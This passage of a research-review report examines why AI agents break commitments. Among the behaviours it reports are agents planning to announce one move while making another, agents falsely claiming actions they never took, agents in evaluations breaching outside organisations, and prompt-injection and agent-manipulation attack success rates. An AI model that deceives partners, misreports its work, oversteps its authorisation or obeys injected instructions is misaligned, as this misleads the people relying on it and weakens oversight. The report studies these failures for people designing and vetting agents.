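Afterwards, every agent sees what the others did and earned, scores its trust in each of them from 1 ("will definitely defect/lie") to 5 ("reliably follows through"), and uses these scores in its next plan. The researchers ran each combination 20 times, so each model makes 1,000 decisions in each game when all five agents run on the same model.

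The table shows how often agents in these same-model groups broke their announcements. The figure in brackets is the share of broken announcements where the agent's private plan already differed from what it announced.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (100%) | 98.4% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% (32%) | 98.6% (100%) | 36.6% (74%) |
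| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% (54%) | 10.2% (28%) | 53.8% (89%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% (4%) | 65.7% (87%) | 61.9% (44%) |
| Public Goods | 25.5% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) | 19.8% (92%) |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% (76%) | 25.0% (75%) | 0% |

How often a model breaks its announcements varies much more from game to game than the averages differ between models. The rate ranges from 15.3% to 96.7% for GPT-5.2, from 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick, and from 0% to 61.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements in the Weakest Link game, but a partner who expected the same in the Volunteer's Dilemma would have been badly wrong. A single honesty score for a model would therefore be little use to anyone choosing a partner for a particular job.

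Game theory predicts some of the spread. In the Weakest Link game, effort above the group's minimum is wasted, and lowering the minimum reduces everyone's payoff. An agent whose partners believe its announcement therefore does best by keeping it, as in the Stag Hunt. The three models' average rate of broken announcements was lowest in this game, and the Claude agents all chose the full effort of 5 in every round and earned the maximum payoff.

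Across all the same-model groups, about four in five broken announcements were planned, meaning the agent's private plan already named a different move. The share varies with the game, and in four of the 17 combinations with any broken announcements, most breaks were unplanned. The clearest case is GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where only 4.5% of the breaks were planned. There the agents mostly announced what they intended to do, then chose a different move after reading the others' announcements.

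Shi and colleagues point out that even the planned share measures only self-reported planning, because a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the choice. The prompts may also have raised this share. The planning prompt has separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will say, which suggests that the two may differ, and the final prompt repeats the agent's plan.

The Volunteer's Dilemma also shows a weakness in the earlier study's win-win category, which assumes that everyone else does as announced. If two of three players have announced that they will volunteer, either can gain a point by backing out, as long as the other does not. If both back out, all three get −5. With real partners, 60% of the Claude agents and 98% of the Llama agents broke their announcements in the first round, and every agent got −5 in all 20 runs with each model, so nobody had volunteered.

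### Trust scores rose with honesty, not with cooperation

Agents often became more honest over the ten rounds. In the Public Goods game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke all of its announcements in the first round and 8% in the last. The average trust between its agents rose from 1.00 to 4.19, and their payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, out of a possible 7.50. The agents learned from each other's behaviour and cooperated more as their announcements became more reliable.

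GPT-5.2 also went from breaking 97% of its announcements to breaking 5%, but its payoff stayed close to 5.00, the payoff each player gets when nobody contributes. Its agents had learned to say truthfully that they would contribute little or nothing. The same thing happened when one GPT-5.2 agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four Claude Opus 4.6 agents. All five ordered the expensive dish throughout and earned 2.00 a round, though each would have earned 3.00 if all had ordered the cheap one. When the GPT-5.2 agent announced first, the Claude agents' average trust in it rose from 2.76 in the first five rounds to 4.06 in the last five.

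A high trust score here means that an agent's statements are accurate, not that it is a good partner. A supplier can earn a perfect score by honestly saying that it will not deliver anything to anyone. Accuracy is still useful, because a buyer who knows that a supplier will not deliver can go elsewhere.

Honesty did not always improve over successive rounds. GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements in the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma and about a third from the fourth round on. In the Diner's Dilemma, it never broke fewer than 90%.

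### When models differ over what an announcement means

Firms will often run their agents on models from different developers. Shi and colleagues therefore also placed one or two agents of one model in a group that otherwise ran on another. The largest losses occurred in the Diner's Dilemma. For five diners, the payoffs are as follows:

| What the five diners order | Cheap diners get | Expensive diners get |
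|---|---|---|
| All cheap | 3.00 | – |
| One expensive, four cheap | 1.80 | 6.80 |
| One cheap, four expensive | −1.80 | 3.20 |
| All expensive | – | 2.00 |

A single Llama 4 Maverick agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 a round, while they earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. It did worse when it announced last and could read all the other announcements first, earning 0.23 among the GPT agents and −0.10 among the Claude agents. The gap appeared in the first round and had not closed by the tenth. With the roles reversed, a single Claude agent announcing first among four Llama agents earned 5.99, not far from the maximum of 6.80, while they earned 1.95 each.

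The researchers attribute this to differences in how the models treat announcements. Llama 4 Maverick behaves as if announcements were binding, so when the others announce the cheap dish, it orders the cheap dish too. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 behave as if announcements were not binding. They announce the cheap dish, order the expensive one, and leave Llama to pay for part of their meals. If so, reading more announcements would only give Llama more false information to act on, which fits its lower payoff when it announced last.

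This explanation does not fit the all-Llama groups well, because those agents nearly always announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. If they had treated announcements as binding, or had copied what the others announced, they would have ordered the expensive dish. Perhaps Llama 4 Maverick tends to order the cheap dish whatever anyone announces, in which case partners who order the expensive one will profit from it. This cannot be the full explanation either, because the order of announcements changed the payoffs, so the agents must have responded to the announcements in some way. An experiment that varied the others' announcements while holding everything else constant could separate the two explanations.

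The gaps were smaller in the Public Goods game than in the restaurant game, at most 0.45 points. Shi and colleagues also describe the gaps in the El Farol Bar game as minimal, but their full results include some very large ones. For example, a Claude agent that announced first among four Llama agents earned 7.40, while each Llama agent earned 0.04. Groups of Llama agents almost always stayed at home, which pays 0 whatever the others do, so the Claude agent probably earned more by going to the bar, without exploiting them.

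Whatever the mechanism, a firm cannot use an agent's record with copies of itself to predict how it will fare with another developer's agents. The researchers recommend testing the actual combination before deployment. They leave for future work the question of what happens if the prompt tells all the agents whether an announcement counts as binding, which seems an obvious and easy test.

### Whether a broken announcement is a broken promise

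In the restaurant game, groups made up only of Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, the highest rate of any model, yet earned 2.99 points a round, almost the maximum for a group that cooperates. GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% and earned 2.00. The rates are similar because the measure only records whether an agent's move matched its announcement. The GPT agents broke promises that would have helped the others, whereas the Llama agents announced moves that would have cost the others money and then didn't make them.

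Only the GPT agents broke a promise in the ordinary sense, because people promise things that the other side wants. The Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish and then didn't, which is closer to dropping a warning than to breaking a promise, so nobody at their table had grounds for complaint. Yet their average trust in one another was 1.07 out of 5, the lowest in any same-model group, because the scale measures only whether players do what they say.

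Those announcements were also useful, because a diner who always does the opposite of what it announces is as predictable as one who always does what it announces, as long as there are only two dishes and the partner knows the habit.

It is harder to say whether the assigned announcements in the April experiment were promises. The models did not choose them, and no partner relied on them. The prompt's only goal was the highest payout, and it did not mention honesty. A person who found a note saying "you have promised to catch two fish" might reasonably ask who had made the promise on their behalf. On this view, the 56.6% measures how little weight models give a statement that someone else attributes to them when the instructions give them no reason to care about it.

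Shi and colleagues defend their design by arguing that a model that breaks an assigned commitment would probably also break its own. Their second experiment gives this some support, since agents in the same-model groups broke 49% of the announcements they had written themselves. But the two experiments used different models, prompts and numbers of rounds, so their rates are not directly comparable. The announcements in both also fell short of ordinary promises. The agents knew that their goal was to maximise their payout, the announcements were cheap talk by design, and in several of the games theory predicts that a selfish player will disregard them.

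Like the results of Tewolde and colleagues, these rates come from models instructed to act selfishly, so they do not show what models would do if a firm told its agent to keep its promises. In practice, not every unkept promise would count against an agent, because the recipient can release it from a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) examines this case.

### Promises that an agent cannot keep

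An agent can also fail its partner without any temptation, by promising something it has no means of doing. A chatbot that answers "Sure, I'll remind you at 9 am" may not run again until the user writes to it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, define an empty commitment as a promise of a later action that nothing in the agent's tools or the system that runs it can carry out. (In game theory this would not count as a commitment, because it binds nobody.) They cite the philosopher John Searle's point that a promise presupposes that the speaker can perform the act. A promise can be empty in three ways:

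- **Capability.** The agent has no tool for the action, as when it promises to email a summary but cannot send email, or to remember something for next time but has no memory.
- **Timing.** The action falls at a moment when the agent will not be running and has no way to schedule it.
- **Delegation.** The agent promises that a colleague will call back, but it cannot pass the request to anyone.

Whether a promise is empty depends only on the agent's setup, so people can check for this as soon as the agent makes the promise. Failures that follow an honest, feasible promise, such as forgetting it, show up only later. Tang and colleagues also count two related failures. In one, the agent falsely claims that it has already done the action ("Done! Reminder set"). In the other, it promises something it could do by calling a tool but never makes the call.

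Researchers sent 293 requests to four open-weight models (models published for anyone to run), each with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The requests asked the assistant to send a reminder, report news of an event, call back, deliver something later or remember something. The models ran in five set-ups: no tools, basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and basic tools plus one of a scheduler, a memory or a ticketing system. An automatic checker labelled the replies.

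With no tools and no information about their own limits, the models failed in 45.9% of replies. They made an empty promise in 37.2% of replies and claimed to have done something that had not happened in 8.7%. The best model, Qwen3.5 9B, failed in about 35% of replies and the worst, Ministral 3 14B, in about 60%. Requests to remember something were by far the hardest, with failures in 82% of replies. Giving the models a scheduler reduced the overall failure rate to 14.8%. Even then, they did not call the scheduler for 7.6% of the promises that needed it, not counting replies that mainly asked the user for details.

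The 45.9% failure rate with no tools is probably higher than it would be in everyday use. Tang and colleagues wrote just over half of the requests from templates, because people in public chat logs rarely ask a chatbot to do something later. The models failed on 52% of the template requests, compared with 26% of those taken from real voice commands and 12% of those from customer support. The checker also tends to flag replies that human annotators consider acceptable. Even if every such disagreement is resolved in the models' favour, the failure rate with no tools is at least 31.5%.

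GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer and larger model, did far better. It failed in 4.4% of replies with no tools, and in 5,860 replies across all the set-ups it never claimed to have done something it had not done. It usually told the user that it could not do the task, or how to get it done another way. The comparison is not strict, because GPT-6.1 Sol also judged its own replies and ran at different settings. It is also little evidence about the temptation to defect, since an assistant gives up nothing by setting a reminder.

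The researchers then tried three remedies on the smaller models and also measured how often each remedy made the models refuse requests they could have fulfilled.

| Remedy | Change in failures, no tools | Change in failures, with scheduler | Change in needless refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the agent's limits in the prompt | −20.9 points | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruct it to call the right tool or decline | −40.6 points | −4.4 | +8.8 |
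| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −42.5 points | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Stating the agent's limits nearly halves the failures when the agent can do nothing, because the models then admit that they can't act. It has no measurable effect when the agent has a scheduler. Checking and rewriting the reply works best, but it adds no tool call. If an assistant promised a reminder without setting one, the user gets an honest answer without the reminder.

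## What can break a commitment after it is made

Even if the clinic's agent intends to delete the patient records as promised and has a working deletion tool, and no buyer tempts it or its principal to keep the data, the agent still has to keep to the promise until the job is done. Since 2025, researchers have measured several ways agents fail to do this, mostly using goals or rules as stand-ins for promises.

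### Drifting from the goal

Goal drift happens when an agent gradually departs from the goal its principal gave it, although nobody has changed that goal. The clinic's agent could drift if repeated emails mentioned how useful the records would be for research, until keeping a copy seemed reasonable to it.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in a simulated investment fund. They made a language model the portfolio manager and stated its goal in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The goal was either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Every stock served only one of the two, so the agent's purchases revealed which goal it was following. The agent also received news articles and emails from stakeholders that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction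 to switch. The drift score is the share of its budget that the agent put into stocks serving its stated goal without this pressure, minus the share it put into them under pressure. An agent whose share falls from 80% to 60% under pressure scores 0.2.

All four models drifted to some degree (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini). When the prompt merely stated the goal, the scores ran from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. (A token is a short piece of text, on average a little less than a word.)

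Newer models drift much less in the same fund. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 simulated quarters in GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Their prompt was more explicit than the one in the 2025 experiment, which probably helped, but GPT-4o mini still drifted with the same prompt.

The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund until it drifted from its goal, and handed the fund and its whole history to a newer model for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. With step-by-step reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. In a related test, several models put each new budget into the right stocks but never sold the wrong ones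 they had inherited.

Arike and colleagues found that drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue whatever pattern the agent's history contained. If that tendency causes drift, a small breach is dangerous mainly because the agent may repeat it. A partner who notices a breach should object at once, so that the correction also enters the agent's history, and should ask the agent to repair the breach as well as behave better in future.

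An agent that usually does well can still fail suddenly in a long run. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business. Some runs lasted more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop from which it rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to the agent's memory filling up. A partner who has seen three good runs therefore can't rule out that the fourth will fail badly.

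Agents have also gone beyond what they were authorised to do. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the company Hugging Face, according to METR's investigation (August 2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

### Losing the promise from the record

A language model's information about a job comes from the text in its context window. When that text grows too long, the software running the agent usually replaces the older part with a summary. If the summary leaves out a promise, the agent loses it.

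Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested how this affects rules. In each of nine scenarios, an agent received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and then did a long stretch of routine work. The software summarised the history, and a user asked for something that broke the rule. Seven models, each from a different developer, went through the scenarios three times. With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After one summary, they broke rules in 30% of runs, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Chen also had another model judge whether each summary preserved the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where it was preserved and in 38% of the 315 where it wasn't.

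The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Violations rose by 50 points for rules particular to one company, such as a spending limit, but only by 6 points for safety norms that developers train into their models. A promise to a business partner is like a spending limit in that the model won't know it from training if the summary leaves it out.

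The location of the rule mattered just as much. In a test with three models, the summary caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the software left untouched. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was an instruction from the user, and by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory. A promise that an agent makes during a negotiation is in the part of the record that can be summarized, unless somebody copies it elsewhere.

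Chen's summaries were very short, so the results exaggerate the problem for an agent with room for longer ones. With a 300-word limit, 88% of the rules survived, compared with 23% at 15 words. Copying the rule word for word into the record after every summary took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. A partner can ask beforehand whether the agent's operator does this.

An agent may keep a commitment less reliably as a conversation goes on, even while the text of the commitment remains in its context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models eight formatting rules at the start of a software-debugging job. Three required something in every answer, such as an incident number, and five forbade something, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 included the incident number every time, but its compliance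 with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 33% at the sixteenth. Three of the four models with rule-by-rule data showed the same gap between requirements and prohibitions, while Gemma 4 31B kept nearly all the rules throughout.

Many promises between firms are prohibitions, such as not to disclose a price or not to supply a competitor. If the pattern carries over to these, a supplier's agent might keep sending its weekly report on time for months after it started leaking the report's contents, and the punctual reports would reassure the buyer. The pattern may well not carry over, because Gamage tested only formatting habits and notes that nobody has yet tested whether rules with real consequences decay at the same rate. Repeating the rules restored compliance in these tests too.

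### Remembering too much

Losing the record can undo a promise, but keeping all of it can also be risky, because a complete record preserves every past slip by the other side. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play four games against each other for up to 500 rounds. They told the players that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another and instructed them to aim for the highest long-run total. Under those conditions even a selfish player has reason to cooperate, because a partner has many rounds in which to retaliate. The researchers varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80, and ran each setting three times.

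The table shows how often seven open-weight models cooperated when they could see the last 2 rounds and when they could see the last 80. In the Traveler's Dilemma, players name a sum of money and gain by undercutting each other, so cooperating means naming the highest sum.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
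| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100% → 100% | 99% → 98% | 89% → 8% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100% → 100% | 83% → 46% | 99% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% → 100% | 74% → 53% | 70% → 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% → 100% | 75% → 4% | 93% → 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% → 85% | 75% → 50% | 25% → 17% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92% → 21% | 44% → 5% | 42% → 3% |

The fourth game was the Trust Game, in which Gemma-3-12B's cooperation fell from 51% to 10%. Across the 28 combinations of model and game, Liu and colleagues report that cooperation declined in 18 and stayed at 95% or more in 10. Larger size did not prevent the decline. GPT-OSS-120B, which is much larger than Gemma-3-12B, cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma but in almost no rounds of the Public Goods Game with the long record. Some results varied a lot between runs, so single cells of the table are less reliable than the overall pattern.

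The researchers' explanation is that a single defection provokes retaliation, and a long record keeps both in view for 80 rounds, long after a player with a short record would have moved on. To test this in the Trust Game, they replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, keeping the text the same length. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the damage comes from what the record contains. Making the models reason step by step often reduced cooperation. In the game where reasoning hurt it most, Llama-3.3-70B with 80 rounds visible cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 7% with it.

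The players had made no promises, and the seven models are not among the strongest of 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial agents. The mechanism still matters for long partnerships, where some accidental failure is almost certain. An operator could keep the full text of every commitment but shorten the record of past dealings. However, an agent that sees only the last two rounds will usually see no cheating by a partner who cheats once in ten.

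### Missing the moment to act

An agent may have the promise on record and still fail to act on it when the time comes. Psychologists call the ability to carry out an intention at the right moment prospective memory, and distinguish it from recalling a fact when somebody asks.

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well language models recall a fact when asked with how often they bring it up unasked when it becomes relevant. In a typical case, a user mentions that his cello is in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things, and then says he has arrived. A good assistant reminds him of the cello. When asked directly for such facts, GPT-4o answered correctly at least 98% of the time, even after 100,000 tokens of other conversation. But it brought them up unasked over 90% of the time in the shortest conversations and under 40% of the time in the longest.

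An agent's ability to list its promises correctly is very weak evidence that it will keep them. Sending the agent a reminder on the day a promise is due is much more useful, because it turns the task into one that models are good at.

Explicit requests also help. The cello's owner never asked for a reminder, but when users in similar cases told GPT-4.1 to warn them if they forgot something, its success rate rose from 57% to 100% in short conversations, and from 32% to 81% at 40,000 tokens. Hard work between the promise and its due date lowers the success rate. When a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had to solve a competition mathematics problem in between, its success rate fell from about 76% after the shortest solutions to about 40% after the longest.

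Newer models act more often, including when they shouldn't. With extensive reasoning, GPT-5.2 gave the right reminder in 98% of the straightforward cases, compared with 63% for GPT-4o. When the user had already dealt with the problem, the right response was not to mention it, which GPT-5.2 did 44% of the time and GPT-4o 83%. An agent that behaved like GPT-5.2 would seldom miss a delivery, but it might well deliver an order that the buyer had cancelled.

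*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested how well models keep promises that can change after they are made. Eight models went through a simulated week of 80 steps, doing everyday activities while carrying out 81 tasks at the right moments. Some tasks arose on one day and fell due on another, and users cancelled or rescheduled others. The researchers tried eight set-ups, including a to-do list and a periodic prompt to check for anything due. The main score penalises both missed tasks and unnecessary actions. The best set-up, which let the agent turn on the periodic prompt itself, averaged 65.1% across the models. GPT-5.4 scored highest with it, at 79.1%.

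The results were worst for the tasks most like long-term commitments. No set-up completed more than 50.0% of the tasks that carried over to a later day, or more than 47.2% of those that users had changed. With the to-do list, agents took a third fewer unnecessary actions but completed fewer of the carried-over tasks than with no aid (37.5% against 44.6%). The week included only seven carried-over tasks, so that difference may be due to chance. Agents don't have to rely on a model's own sense of timing, since an ordinary calendar program can start them when something is due.

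### Manipulation by text and by other agents

Any agent that reads emails, web pages or files may encounter instructions that strangers wrote to hijack it.

The best recent measurement comes from a public competition whose organisers worked with AI companies and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection on 13 leading models, and that 8,648 of them, about 3%, succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, Claude Opus 4.5 would have a 61% chance of withstanding 100 of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would have less than an even chance of withstanding eight.

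These figures probably overstate the everyday danger. The participants knew what the agent was working on and which action they had to cause, while real attackers would usually have to find that out. On the other hand, each attack had only one turn to work. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also gave no sign that anything was wrong, so a partner who read only those replies would not have noticed the successful attacks.

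Repeated attempts raise the risk further. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which participants attempted about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. A selected set of the successful attacks worked on most models nearly 100% of the time within ten tries.

Manipulation can also come from other agents. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) analyses 1,500 episodes from a simulated New York, where hostile agents tried to divert others from their routes. They swayed 56.6% of agents after one contact and 94.8% after several. In 155 episodes an agent resisted at first and gave way later, so an early refusal is weak evidence that the agent will refuse again. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) found that one stubborn or persuasive agent can determine what a whole group concludes.

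One defence is to make agents harder to influence, but this also makes it harder for them to agree, as the same study of groups found. It would also make an agent more likely to ignore a partner's genuine correction, for example that the delivery address was wrong. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) proposes measuring how readily an agent gives way overall separately from how much more readily it gives way to valid corrections than to manipulation. An agent that gives way to 5% of both is no better at telling them apart than one that gives way to 95% of both, so a low rate of successful attacks may only reflect stubbornness.

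### When the model is replaced

An AI model that negotiates a five-year supply agreement for a firm will probably be changed or replaced before the agreement ends. The firm may upgrade to a newer model, fine-tune the old one (train it further on the firm's data), or switch to another developer's model. Whether the promise survives such a change depends partly on whether it was the firm's promise or the model's.

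Tang and colleagues, following earlier work on agents, define a commitment as an action that a debtor owes to a creditor, and note that one agent cannot directly commit another. When a firm replaces the model that made a commitment, the new model owes the partner nothing if the old model was the debtor. If the firm was the debtor, it remains bound, just as a company does after the employee who signed a contract leaves. The partner should insist that the firm be the debtor, because the firm will still be there to pay damages. But the firm's liability doesn't ensure that the new model keeps the promise. If the new model never received the instruction to delete a clinic's patient records, the clinic could sue the firm, but the records would still be exposed.

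A successor model's conduct depends on the history it inherits as well as its own dispositions. Menon and colleagues showed that a successor can take on its predecessor's drift. They also changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 quarters and let the same model continue with its history in view. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. This suggests that a history of kept promises might also carry over to a successor, although the researchers did not test this.

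The same result implies that a principal can delete a model's promise by rewriting its prompt, if the model switches to the new instructions at once. A model that follows its current instructions protects a partner against the model drifting, but not against the principal changing those instructions.

Fine-tuning an agent on one task can change its dispositions in others. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of long-term reasoning, all from the Public Goods Game. When the model could see 80 rounds of history, its cooperation in that game rose from 50% to 100%. Cooperation also rose in three games that were not part of the training, from 85% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the Trust Game and from 17% to 96% in the Traveler's Dilemma, although some Traveler's Dilemma runs at other history lengths still ended in defection. The model's scores on mathematics,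 general knowledge and programming barely moved, so a partner who ran only such ability tests before and after the update would have concluded that little had changed.

The researchers intended this change, and it was welcome. The experiment doesn't show whether training for an unrelated purpose, such as processing invoices faster, would make the model less willing to cooperate. It also didn't test whether the model would still keep a promise it had made before the training, which is what a long-term partner would most want to know.

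Firms can also replace parts of an agent that partners never think about, such as the model that wrote the summaries in Chen's experiment. A contract that requires notice of a new model should therefore cover the summarizing model too, though partners may not be able to verify the notice.

### Which causes better models remove

The causes of broken commitments differ in how much a partner can expect the next generation of models to help, and in what the partner can find out before relying on the agent.

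| Cause | Do newer models fail less? | What a partner can learn beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Goal drift | Yes, unless they inherit a history of drift | Results of long trial runs under pressure |
| Promise lost in a summary | No clear trend; it depends on which model writes the summary | Whether the operator keeps promises outside the summary |
| Long record of past slips | Unknown for the strongest models | How much history the agent sees |
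| Missed moment | Yes, but with more unnecessary actions | Whether a calendar program starts the agent |
| Manipulation | Only weakly linked to general capability | Success rates in public attack tests |
| Replacement | No | Whether the contract requires notice and new tests |

Newer models alone do the least to remove three causes of broken commitments, and these causes need different remedies. Losing the promise in a summary is the easiest to fix, because the operator can add a few lines of text and an auditor can check for them. Firms usually replace a model to get a better one, so more frequent releases would make replacement more common. Notice and new tests reduce the risk from replacement but do not remove it.

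Manipulation is the hardest of these problems to deal with. Attack success rates in the public competition varied widely between models, so the choice of model matters a great deal, and a partner can look up these rates in advance. But they are averages over many attackers, and a partner can't tell from them whether someone has already hijacked a particular agent.

Drift is also hard to catch while it happens. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that drift grows out of steps that each look plausible, and that checking the finished work may reveal the problem only after much of the effort has gone. By then, the clinic's records would have left the building. The clinic would do better to check at intervals during the job and compare the behaviour each time with the original agreement, because a comparison with last week's behaviour would miss a slow change.

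## Predicting another agent: theory of mind and its limits

A partner who checks an agent's work at intervals learns what has already gone wrong, but to decide beforehand whether to rely on the agent, the partner has to predict what it will do. People predict each other largely by working out what the other person believes, wants and intends, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. In the best-known test of it, the false-belief test, a child watches a girl put a marble in a basket and leave the room, and then sees somebody move the marble to a box. The experimenter asks where the girl will look when she comes back. A child who names the basket understands that the girl will act on her belief even though it is now false. Children typically develop this ability between three and seven, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

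Theory of mind has orders, which count the levels of reasoning about what others think. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) define these orders in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*. An agent of order 0 responds to its partner only as part of the surroundings. An agent of order 1 assumes its partner is of order 0, predicts what such a partner would do, and picks the best reply ("I think you will turn left"). An agent of order 2 assumes its partner is of order 1 ("I think that you think I will turn left"), and so on. Dafoe and colleagues cite research that people can follow at least seven levels, but Mu and colleagues cite evidence that people typically use no more than two.

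### What prediction could add to trust

In the trust game, investing is profitable on average if the trustee will share with a probability above 0.5. An investor with theory of mind can estimate that probability by considering what the trustee wants, and therefore whether it intends to keep its word. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of two researchers choosing a problem. One prefers problem C and would like company, and the other is happy with any problem as long as they work together. If the second doesn't know what the first prefers, they may choose different problems. Once the second knows, both choose C without either having to promise anything. Predicting a partner is harder when interests conflict, because a partner who would gain by cheating also gains by hiding that intention. The remedy is a costly signal, which is something too difficult to fake, such as a good grade in a hard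 course.

A partner that means to keep its word today may be tempted to break it next year. The trustee's 11-point deposit, for example, stops deterring it once the returns pass 22 points. An investor who foresees such returns can ask for a larger deposit beforehand, without needing to judge the trustee's character.

The agent must also know what its partner expects of it. Suppose a supplier's agent splits a late order in two so that half arrives on time. The buyer, who has hired a crew to unload one lorry on one day, sees this as a broken agreement. Agents that lack theory of mind may fail to foresee how others will interpret their actions, or may withhold information that the others need, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, and they can do either in good faith.

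### How understanding can undo cooperation

A better model of the partner can also make both sides worse off. In the Traveler's Dilemma, an airline loses identical items belonging to two travellers and asks each to name a price privately. If the prices are equal, it pays both travellers that price. Otherwise, the traveller who named the lower price gets $2 more than that price, and the other gets $2 less than it. Tewolde and colleagues use prices from $2 to $5. The table shows what either traveller gets for naming each price.

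| Price named | Other names $2 | Other names $3 | Other names $4 | Other names $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$2** | $2 | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| **$3** | $0 | $3 | $5 | $5 |
| **$4** | $0 | $1 | $4 | $6 |
| **$5** | $0 | $1 | $2 | $5 |

Both travellers would like to name $5 and get $5 each. But naming $4 earns more than naming $5 if the other names $4 or $5, and the same if the other names less, so a careful traveller never names $5. Each can work out that the other won't name $5 either. Once $5 is ruled out, $3 is always at least as good as $4, and once $4 is ruled out, $2 is always better than $3, so both name $2 and get $2.

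Each step requires one more order of theory of mind. Suppose a player of order 0 names the highest price, and players of higher orders reason from there.

| Order | Price named | Earns against a player of the same order | Earns against a player who names $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| 1 | $4 | $4 | $6 |
| 2 | $3 | $3 | $5 |
| 3 or more | $2 | $2 | $4 |

A player earns more by thinking one step further than its partner, but when both do it, each loses a dollar per step. A player can also think too far. Against someone who naively names $5, a player of order 3 earns less than a player who doesn't think at all.

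The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, where both players have reason to defect in the last round. If each knows that the other knows this, neither has any future cooperation to protect in the round before, and each further level of mutual knowledge removes the reason to cooperate in one more round. Dafoe and colleagues point out that if there are fewer levels of mutual knowledge than rounds, cooperation cannot unravel completely.

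A commitment stops the unravelling. Suppose each traveller puts down a deposit and loses it by naming less than $5. With a deposit above $1, a traveller who expects the other to name $5 should name $5 too. With a deposit above $3, naming $5 is best whatever the other does. The number of levels either of them can follow then no longer matters, whereas without a deposit they do better if they understand each other less.

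### How machines model their partners

The oldest approach is to infer a partner's type from its behavior. Suppose half the suppliers in a market are reliable and keep 99% of their promises, and the other half are careless and keep 80%. A buyer that knows nothing else gives its supplier a 50% chance of being reliable. A reliable supplier is about 1.24 times as likely to keep a promise as a careless one (0.99 divided by 0.80), so after ten kept promises the chance is 89%. If the supplier then breaks the eleventh, the chance falls to 30%, because a careless supplier is 20 times as likely to break a promise.

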